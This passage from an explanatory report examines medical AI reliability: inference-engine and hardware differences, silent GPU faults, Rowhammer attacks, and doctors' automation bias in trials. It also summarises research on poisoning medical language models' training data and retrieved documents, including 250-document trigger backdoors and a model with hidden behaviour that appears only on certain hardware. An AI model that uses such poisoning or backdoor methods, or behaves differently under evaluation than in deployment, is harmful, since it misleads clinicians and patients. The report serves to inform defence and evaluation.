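Rounding differences remained after Pape and colleagues had matched the settings, and they raised some scores and lowered others. For example, engines often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it later, which changes the order of addition. When the researchers turned this feature off, the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose by 3.54 points (seven questions) on Ollama and fell by 0.51 points (one question) on llama.cpp. They also compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found that small differences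 built up across the layers until the most probable token changed, with no single layer at fault.

A model can get similar scores on different software while giving different answers. On the maths problems, the DeepSeek model's answers on Ollama differed from the reference in 27% of cases, but its score fell by only 16.6 points. Some answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. A hospital that compares only total scores would miss these changes.

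The engine also affected safety. Pape and colleagues sent the DeepSeek model prompts designed to make it give harmful help, and the share that succeeded varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The model was easy to manipulate on every engine, whereas almost all of the prompts failed against Llama 3.1 8B, whichever engine ran it. Safety test results from one engine may therefore not hold on another, at least for a model with weak safeguards.

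Readers of published results often can't tell which engine produced them. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that provided no code, only 36% named the engine. The experiments covered models with 4 to 30 billion weights, so they don't show how large the differences are for the biggest commercial models. Commercial services can also vary because their chips, batch sizes and engines can change. Karvonen and colleagues mention a comparison of companies that host Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Some hosts' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to the reference in their use of tools.

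### Medical models and the margin between two answers

A model that is too large or too slow for one chip has to run on several. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, on a single device and on two GPUs with DeepSpeed, a system that splits a model between chips. The weights, questions and decoding settings were the same. The outputs differed on 25.5% of 48,622 unmodified exam questions and on 45.8% of a further 16,407 medical questions.

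Wang and colleagues didn't score these outputs for correctness, so the percentages are only upper limits on how many answers became worse. They also didn't trace the differences on these questions to a cause, and a hidden default like Ollama's could explain some of them. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, moving a model to other hardware and software changed few answers from right to wrong or vice versa. The HuatuoGPT2-7B finding still shows that a hospital can't assume a model will give the same output after moving from one chip to two.

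Whether a numerical difference changes an answer depends on the margin, which is the lead of the top answer over the runner-up. Call their scores on the original system s₁ and s₂, and the changes in those scores on the new system e₁ and e₂. The runner-up overtakes the top answer only if

e₂ − e₁ > s₁ − s₂

If no score can change by more than ε, an answer that leads the next by more than 2ε will stay first. Suppose rounding can move each score by up to half a percentage point. If the assistant puts a torn aorta at 62% and a heart attack at 20%, the torn aorta will stay first, but at 41.0% and 40.5% the two could swap places.

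Rounding therefore mostly affects cases in which the model's top options have nearly equal scores. If two diagnoses swap places, a doctor who sees both scores loses little, but one who sees only the top diagnosis may treat the wrong disease. Near-ties can also be only about wording, as in the choice between "know" and "have", which still changed the rest of the answer.

Long answers contain more such choices. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 30-token answer would have a 3% chance of at least one change, and a 1,000-token answer 63%. This helps explain why reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, diverge so often.

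Wang and colleagues also searched for inputs that would make the two systems give different answers. They altered medical images very slightly, looking for a version that the model still got right on one chip but wrong on several. They found one for 21 to 43% of images with image-only models, and for 32 to 98% with models that handle images and text. For language models, they added invisible characters to a question until the top two answers were almost tied. With three of the four models, this produced different answers on at least 93% of questions.

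These success rates show how easily someone can construct an input on which the systems disagree. Ordinary patients' scans and notes don't come from a search for the narrowest margin, so the rates don't measure how often they would cause a disagreement. The search is useful for finding weak points before a hospital installs a system, and for estimating what an attacker could do. Pape and colleagues cite studies in which researchers gave a model hidden behaviour that only a particular platform's arithmetic triggers. Such a model could pass every test on the engine its buyer used for evaluation, then show the hidden behaviour on the engine used for patients.

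### How a chip gives a wrong result without an alarm

A large enough margin protects an answer from rounding errors because those errors are small. A large margin gave no protection against the compiler bug at Anthropic, which could drop the most probable token however large its lead. A defective chip can also make errors of any size. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a faulty GPU at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. They made it repeat one matrix multiplication 920,000 times. Where the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, it occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

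Many chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits with each piece of data. The usual codes can repair one wrong bit and detect two. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that these codes can't detect an error in a calculation. If the circuit that multiplies two numbers gives a wrong product, the memory stores that product along with extra bits that match it.

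Such faults can come from manufacturing defects, radiation or wear. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before installation caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use, so chips that pass a test at installation need testing again later. The chips' manufacturer suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The error rate usually rose once a chip began to fail.

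Meta, which runs one of the world's largest collections of AI hardware, reported in 2025 that silent data corruption now affects about one device in a thousand. Random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays historically affected about one device in a million.

### Finding the defective chips

Meta uses three methods to find faulty chips. Fleetscanner runs test calculations whenever a machine is down for maintenance, and takes 45 to 60 days to cover all the machines. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside a machine's normal work, and covers all the machines in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores on which programs crash or fail unusually often, without running any tests. Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

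Standard tests miss many defective chips because they don't use the inputs that trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance report that general stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, say that a chip maker's diagnostic programs miss about 30%. The figures may differ because the two groups counted different tests and faults. Some faults also appear very rarely. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had first raised suspicion, some chips went wrong every time and others about once in 100 million replays.

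The most direct check is to run the same calculation on two machines and compare the results. But if the order of addition can vary, healthy machines will also give different results. Zheng and colleagues therefore fixed the order of every operation, so that healthy machines always gave identical results and any difference pointed to a fault. ByteDance's engineers had sometimes spent weeks looking for bugs in correct code before they suspected a chip. The new system, which replays the exact work and data that caused the trouble, has handled 40 incidents and identifies the faulty chip in about an hour.

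A checksum can test a calculation with less computing than repeating it. If a chip multiplies matrices A and B to get C, the row totals of C should equal A multiplied by the row totals of B, which takes far less work than a second full multiplication. With 16-bit numbers, however, rounding alone can make the totals differ. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried checksums on real faulty machines and found them unreliable. Lei and colleagues got better results by using the higher precision in which GPUs add up products internally. Their system, Aegis, uses quick checks to find suspicious results and repeats those calculations when the chip would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed the work by 0.86%. Most of the incidents had not triggered the alarms built into the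 training software.

### What faults do to training

A fault while the model is answering a question may spoil one answer, but a fault during training can change the weights and so affect every later answer. Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts some text and the software measures the error, called the loss. In the backward pass, the software calculates adjustments to each weight, called gradients, to reduce the loss.

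Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each of these machines and on a healthy one. In any one step, the faults changed the gradients by at most 5.1% of their overall size. The weights slowly drifted away from those on the healthy machine, but the loss stayed almost identical, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the faults.

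The drift did not necessarily make the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a particular task) on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most of the faulty machines, the resulting models were about as accurate as those from the healthy one. They answered some questions differently, but no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model got every test question wrong. The same machine produced normal models on two other tasks, so testing it on those would not have revealed the problem. On other machines, similar jumps came earlier and training recovered. A later article, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, likewise found on real faulty hardware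 that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Real faults are hard to control, so other researchers insert artificial ones. Computers store a number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, some digits and an exponent that gives its size. Changing one of the last digits hardly matters, but flipping one bit in the exponent can multiply or divide the number by 65,536 or more. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small models, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

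The timing of the fault mattered too. Most faults in the forward pass caused only a brief rise in the loss or none at all. Faults in the backward pass corrupted the gradients, and the damage lasted longer because the training software carries a running average of past gradients into later steps. In a test with frequent faults, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. When the researchers inserted faults in only one step out of a thousand, the final loss was the same as without any.

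*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an important exception to the rule that forward-pass faults fade. Faults in queries and keys, the sets of numbers a language model uses to work out which earlier words matter for the current one, hardly affected the loss at first but caused the largest differences by the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused a large immediate rise in the loss that later faded. An alarm that responds to sudden jumps in the loss may therefore miss the faults that do the most lasting harm. These experiments used models with at most about a billion weights and far more faults than real chips produce, so they are better evidence about which faults last than about how much damage to expect in practice.

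### Whether most faults are harmless

Defective chips look like a minor risk for hospitals compared with an engine's default settings, which lowered one model's score by 16.6 points. Most single wrong bits never affect the output. In 2024, Meta flipped random bits in the weights of a model that recommends content. Even in the most sensitive part it tested, one flipped bit made only 0.4% of outputs wrong. Defective chips are also rare. Aegis found 13 in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 2.7 million. At that rate, a hospital that ran eight GPUs day and night would see one about every 38 years.

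The case is weaker for large suppliers. At the same rate, a company with 10,000 GPUs would get a new defective chip about every eleven days, and that rate counts only the chips that Aegis caught. All the faults that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same chips, so a defective chip can keep giving wrong answers to many hospitals until someone removes it. Meta's figure of 0.4% is for a single flipped bit. With 128 flipped bits, the share of wrong outputs in the same part of the model rose to 40%.

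It is also uncertain how well the figures for a recommendation model apply to language models. Altenbernd and colleagues cite work that found language models less resilient to random bit flips than researchers had assumed, and larger models no more resilient than small ones. Meta considers the natural resilience of AI models inadequate for training in most realistic situations. That seems too strong to describe the fine-tuning results, where most models were fine, but one was ruined, so an operator can't rely on resilience alone.

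Averages also assume that faults happen at random, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. In a technique called Rowhammer, an attacker repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip, which can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. Researchers had long known that this works on ordinary computer memory, and *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it also works on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU that cloud companies rent out. According to *GPUThor* (2026), the earlier researchers used the flipped bits to make AI models less accurate. NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting memory as the main defence, but *GPUThor* produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks and found that this defence was not secure. A hospital can reduce the risk by not sharing its GPUs with programs it doesn't trust, but it then loses some of the savings of a shared cloud service.

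### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to match the engine's settings to those of the reference. This would probably remove the largest differences between engines, but not those due to rounding. Pape and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a test result state the engine, its version, the chip, the number format and the settings. A hospital could demand the same information in its contract.

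Deterministic code fixes the order of addition, so the same request on the same kind of system always gives the same result. Karvonen and colleagues describe a version that works regardless of how many other requests the server is handling. Such code may run more slowly, although ByteDance found no measurable slowdown when it used deterministic code for training. It also can't make different chips or engines give the same result, and a repeatable answer may still be wrong. Deterministic code helps safety by letting engineers reproduce a failure and tell a faulty chip from harmless rounding.

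Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated divergent answers in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, but roughly doubled the memory and time required. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than in full 32-bit operation. Wang and colleagues raised the precision of only the few layers that amplified the differences most. The average success rate of their search for troublesome images fell from 56% to 21%, but only from 93% to 86% for one combination of model and engine.

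Repeating calculations protects against faulty chips. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for unusually large changes to the weights and repeated the training step whenever they found one. This restored the loss to its normal level and slowed training by about 1%. Xia and colleagues always calculate the queries and keys twice and use cheaper checks elsewhere, which slows training by 1.65 to 6.76%. When a life may depend on the answer, a hospital could run the whole question on two machines, doubling the computing for that question but not for routine ones. If both machines use the same deterministic code on the same kind of chip, different answers mean one of the machines is faulty. Matching answers could still be wrong, because both machines run the same model.

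Someone still has to test the model on the engine and chips that will serve patients, with a realistic number of simultaneous users. The hospital needs to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, engine or chips. For an open model, the hospital can also use the trusted-copy check of Karvonen and colleagues, which needed about 300 tokens to detect that a host had compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers. A cryptographic proof that the host ran the right calculation would give more certainty, but one system they cite takes about 44 minutes to prove each token of a small model's answer.

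All of these checks compare a model with a reference copy, so they can't reveal that the reference is wrong. If a faulty chip alters the weights during training, or if the training data contain false medical claims, a machine that computes correctly will reproduce the resulting mistakes exactly.

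## Medical misinformation planted in training data

A language model learns medicine from so much text that its developers can read only a tiny part of it. If the text contains a false claim, the model may learn it. Many false claims are there by accident, but someone could also plant them for models to learn, an attack called data poisoning.

Alber and colleagues at New York University simulated such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They used the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing text containing medical falsehoods. They then replaced 0.5 or 1% of the Pile's material on one of these fields with this text and trained models on the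 altered copies.

The resulting models were more likely to give false information about the chosen topics and also produced more harmful answers on other medical subjects. The researchers then reduced the share of false text step by step. When it was only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. Some of those errors may not come from the planted text, since a model trained on the original Pile also makes mistakes. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

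Even a tiny share of a large training set is a lot of text. Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on LLaMA 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. The articles would total 20 million tokens, or 500 each. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets of the experiment, but the team only estimated what an attack on LLaMA 2 would take.

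### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as models trained on the original text. One reason is that a benchmark covers few of the topics on which a model can be wrong. Suppose medicine has 10,000 topics, an attacker corrupts one, and a benchmark has 1,000 questions on topics picked at random. The benchmark has about a 10% chance of including a question on the corrupted topic. If it includes one and the model gets it wrong, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is much smaller than the standard error of 1.3 points for a score of 80% on 1,000 questions. An attacker can also read a public benchmark and choose a topic it leaves out.

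This can't be the whole explanation, because the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on topics that nobody had targeted. The question format probably matters too. Many medical benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model that picks the correct answer may still write something harmful in reply to an open question.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between benchmark scores and advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful answers to questions about real patients' notes. One poisoned model recommended vaccination in 20% of cases, compared with 99.5% for a version fine-tuned on sound answers. Another recommended dangerous drug combinations in 60% of cases, compared with 0.5%.

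Yang and colleagues slightly overstate how similar the benchmark scores of the poisoned and clean models are. The model that recommended dangerous drugs scored 6.5 points lower than its clean counterpart on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But a model trained to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. A hospital also has no clean counterpart to compare with, and the dangerous-drugs model's PubMedQA score of 61.2% was close to the 61.6% that one of the clean models scored.

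### Why 250 documents were enough

Alber and colleagues measured the planted text as a share of the training data, which suggests that an attacker needs more of it as training sets grow. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

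The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, about a sixth of the smallest share that TechSpot reports for medical falsehoods.

Producing gibberish after a trigger phrase is a much narrower behaviour than giving bad medical advice. The phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so adding clean text probably does little to weaken the learned response. A false claim about a common drug, however, is contradicted by many correct statements about the same drug, and their number grows with the training set. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough may therefore not apply to medical falsehoods. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for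 larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish.

Planted text also has to get into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated what happens to text that outsiders add to ordinary web pages. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would survive collection and filtering, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set. They consider that feasible with automation.

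They also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one vaccine maker over another. When this text made up 0.001% of the training data, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without the planted text. After both models had instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, the difference fell to 2.3 percentage points (53.6% against 51.3%).

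Alber and colleagues, by contrast, found that instruction tuning did not repair their poisoned models. A mild preference between two companies may be easier to overwrite than a false medical claim. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive instruction tuning, and they call earlier findings on the question inconclusive.

### False documents retrieved with the question

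Many assistants search a collection of documents when a question arrives and add the most relevant ones to the prompt. This is useful in medicine because it gives the model access to guidelines newer than its training data. But someone who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers without changing the model's weights. *TRIS* (2026) cites an experiment in which such an attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five planted documents per question.

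False documents can mislead a model even when nobody intended it. According to *MedMeta* (2026), current models often build incorrect retrieved text into their answers without comparing it with what they learned in training or detecting that it contradicts itself. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that models correct some blatant errors, but that subtler falsehoods can still make diagnoses less accurate. For the man with chest pain, a model might reject a document saying that anti-clotting drugs cure a torn aorta, but accept one that merely plays down the difference in blood pressure between his arms.

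An experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, shows how little false text may be needed to mislead a chatbot. In early 2024 her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that other scientists have not reviewed), one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

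In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she gave the chatbots only symptoms, they suggested real conditions first and reached bixonimania after ruling those out. A peer-reviewed paper later cited the condition as real, which she thinks made it more credible to the models. The experiment can't show whether a chatbot learned the name in training or found it through live search, but live search probably explains at least some of the answers because they came within months of the posts.

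*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that malicious instructions hidden in the documents an assistant retrieves are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. That seems right for most hospitals, and it also applies to falsehoods planted in those documents. Hospitals can also do more about this danger, because they can restrict who adds documents, record where each one came from, and delete a false one the same day. Removing a false claim from a model's weights may require the developer to retrain the model.

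### Checking answers against established facts

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that checks the model's answers, so it can catch false claims from either training data or retrieved documents. It uses a knowledge graph, a network in which each link records an established relation between two medical terms, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A program finds the medical terms in an answer, compares what the answer says about them with the graph, and flags statements the graph does not support. According to NYU Langone, the program works with any model, runs on consumer hardware and checks answers almost as fast as the model writes them.

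In a simulation, the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Artsi and colleagues report its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five flags was a false alarm.

A much larger share of the flags would be false alarms in a hospital where harmful answers are rare. If half of the material in the simulation was harmful, the program must have flagged about 21% of the sound material by mistake. At that rate, if it checked 1,000 answers and ten were harmful, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 209. Only one flag in 24 would be correct, and doctors might soon ignore them all.

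The graph also can't be used to determine whether a true statement applies to a particular patient. It can confirm that anti-clotting drugs treat heart attacks, but not that a man with chest pain is having one. It may also flag a correct statement about a new treatment until someone updates the graph. The 91.9% figure comes from falsehoods not designed to evade the check. An attacker with access to a similar graph could test many false claims against it and plant only those that pass.

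### Accidents and attacks

Training data also contains misinformation that no attacker planted. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, contains treatments that doctors have since replaced with better ones.

When errors are scattered at random, the damage depends on how common they are. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training text without aiming at any topic, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ approximately followed the formula

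Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In the simplest theory a is 2, so reducing the corruption to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, but less corruption still meant less damage. In the trigger experiments, by contrast, adding clean text reduced the corrupted share without weakening the attack.

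A low rate of random faults also limits the harm they can do to patients. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 questions, whatever the topic. A hospital that asks it 1,000 questions a day will get a wrong answer about every ten days, and most of these will concern conditions less dangerous than a torn aorta. If an attacker has corrupted only the advice on torn aortas, every wrong answer could kill someone, even if the overall error rate is the same.

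Attacks also change how the layers of the stack combine. With random faults, improving any layer makes the whole more reliable. An attacker needs only one way in and will look for the cheapest. If corrupting the layers would cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the cost of an attack is

c = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

and making any layer but the cheapest harder to corrupt does not change it. Strict filters on the training data don't protect a hospital whose document collection anyone can edit. They also don't stop someone who can alter the weights directly, whether by flipping bits in a chip's memory or by editing the model file. The researchers behind *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts, and its performance on other medical tasks stayed the same.

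Some accidental errors behave more like attacks than like random faults. If thousands of web pages repeat an outdated treatment guideline for one condition, they all push the model towards the same mistake, and all the harm falls on patients with that condition.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the planted text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This mainly helps developers, because a hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data. The hospital can still ask the supplier where the medical text came from and how it was filtered. It can also test the model with its own open-ended questions about decisions where a mistake could kill, and keep the questions secret so that an attacker can't deliberately choose topics they don't cover.

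## Doctors shown wrong suggestions, and the rules that rely on them to notice

Wrong advice from an AI assistant harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Regulators in the European Union and the United States rely on doctors to notice the mistake before that happens. A team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan tested how well doctors do this by planting errors in suggestions from ChatGPT.

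### Six cases, three of them with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, using ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 doctors chosen at random, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The other 22 got the suggestions unaltered. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

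Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors shown unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those shown suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

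Both averages for the second group include three cases with sound suggestions, so they understate the effect of a wrong one. Suppose these doctors scored 84.9% on the three sound cases, like the other group. Their average x on the three corrupted cases then follows from

(84.9 + x) / 2 = 73.3

which gives about 62%, a loss of 23 points. This assumes that the corrupted cases were no harder than the others, and that the errors didn't affect how doctors handled the rest. A doctor who noticed one error might have started to distrust sound suggestions too, in which case the true figure for the corrupted cases would be higher than 62%.

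The same calculation for the most likely diagnosis also gives about 62%. These scores are spread almost exactly as they would be if every answer got either full marks or none, so doctors probably chose a wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the corrupted cases, four times the rate in the other group. If an assistant is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and doctors miss 38% of its errors, a wrong answer gets through in about one case in 50, compared with one in 200 if doctors catch nine errors in ten.

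NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the average loss of 23 points on the corrupted cases works out to about 33 points for the doctors who did consult it.

The overall score is harder to interpret than the diagnosis score because two registrations of the trial describe different marking schemes. In MedPath's copy, the most likely diagnosis earns up to 18 points and every other item at most one, so a doctor could lose more than half the marks for a case by making a single wrong choice. In the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), that diagnosis earns at most two points, the same as several other items. The fall in diagnostic accuracy doesn't depend on this weighting.

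### What the same doctors' colleagues gained from ChatGPT

The Lahore team had already measured the benefit of access to the model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with similar training worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to the model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only ordinary resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), about twice the average loss in the trial with planted errors. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. LUMS reports that the study has since appeared in the journal *Nature Health*.

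An earlier American trial found much less benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared similar groups among 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The Lahore doctors' training may explain why they gained more. But without the model, the American doctors also scored far higher than their counterparts in Pakistan, so they had less room to improve if the two sets of cases were equally hard.

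In Lahore, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it. Those doctors must have ignored or changed many good suggestions, or never asked for them. Under-reliance and over-reliance can therefore occur in the same group of doctors. The doctors with access still outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seemed to have missed.

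The harm in one trial cannot simply be subtracted from the benefit in the other, because the trial with planted errors had no group without ChatGPT, and the two trials may have used different cases and marking schemes. In the benefit trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the most likely diagnosis earns at most two points. Doubling the adjusted loss of 14.0 points gives a loss of 28 points on the corrupted cases, close to the benefit of 27.5. If the trials were comparable, a doctor with a wrong suggestion would therefore do about as well as a doctor with none.

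Other experiments suggest that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy. Showing an explanation with each prediction recovered only 2.2 points, too small a gain to rule out chance.

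Even so, an assistant that is usually right can help on average. If 5% of its suggestions were wrong and each wrong one led to a loss of 28 points, the average loss across all cases would be 1.4 points.

### Three errors, on paper

The trial had only 44 doctors, but chance is very unlikely to explain the result, since even the lower end of the confidence interval is a loss of 8.3 points. A greater weakness is that the trial tested only three errors, which the researchers chose. Depending on how obvious the errors were, they might have fooled anywhere from almost none of the doctors to almost all of them. More doctors would have made the estimate for these three errors more precise, but wouldn't have shown how doctors respond to the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

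Written cases could bias the result in either direction. A doctor at a bedside can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and has stronger reasons to be careful than a volunteer in a study. But that doctor may have other patients waiting, while the volunteers had more than 12 minutes per case and no interruptions.

Half of the suggestions in the affected group were wrong, a share that should make an attentive reader suspicious. Doctors may check less in a hospital where an assistant is right for weeks at a time.

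The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms (X-rays of the breast) that Dratsch and colleagues designed to create this kind of trust. The 27 radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

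| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right, though they were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at the results with correct suggestions would miss the effect of experience. The errors were planted, however, and their rate of 12 in 40 is higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

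Planted errors are still useful because they let researchers observe many responses to wrong advice without waiting for real mistakes. But to estimate harm to patients, a hospital also needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

The Lahore team tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases and optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the doctors were offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases. To help them judge how far to trust the suggestions, half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each suggestion, shown as a number and a coloured light.

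According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and a program would average the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 80% would average 88.3% and produce a red light. Raising the last rating to 95% would bring the average to 93.3% and turn the light orange.

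Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages all six cases, so it can't show whether doctors rejected more wrong suggestions or made better use of sound ones. If the whole gain came from the three corrupted cases, it would average about 15 points on those cases, more than half of the estimated loss in the 2025 trial, although the model and the participants were different. The wide interval is compatible with a gain too small to matter much. Because the same doctors saw both kinds of information, the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure.

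Planted errors may make the lights look more useful than they would be in a hospital. Three capable models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has put into a sound suggestion, but when ChatGPT makes its own mistake on an unusual case, the other models may make the same one. ChatGPT, which wrote the suggestions, is also one of the three models that set the light. A wrong suggestion could then get a high rating, and the doctor might trust it more than without a light, much as uninformative agreement swayed people in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment.

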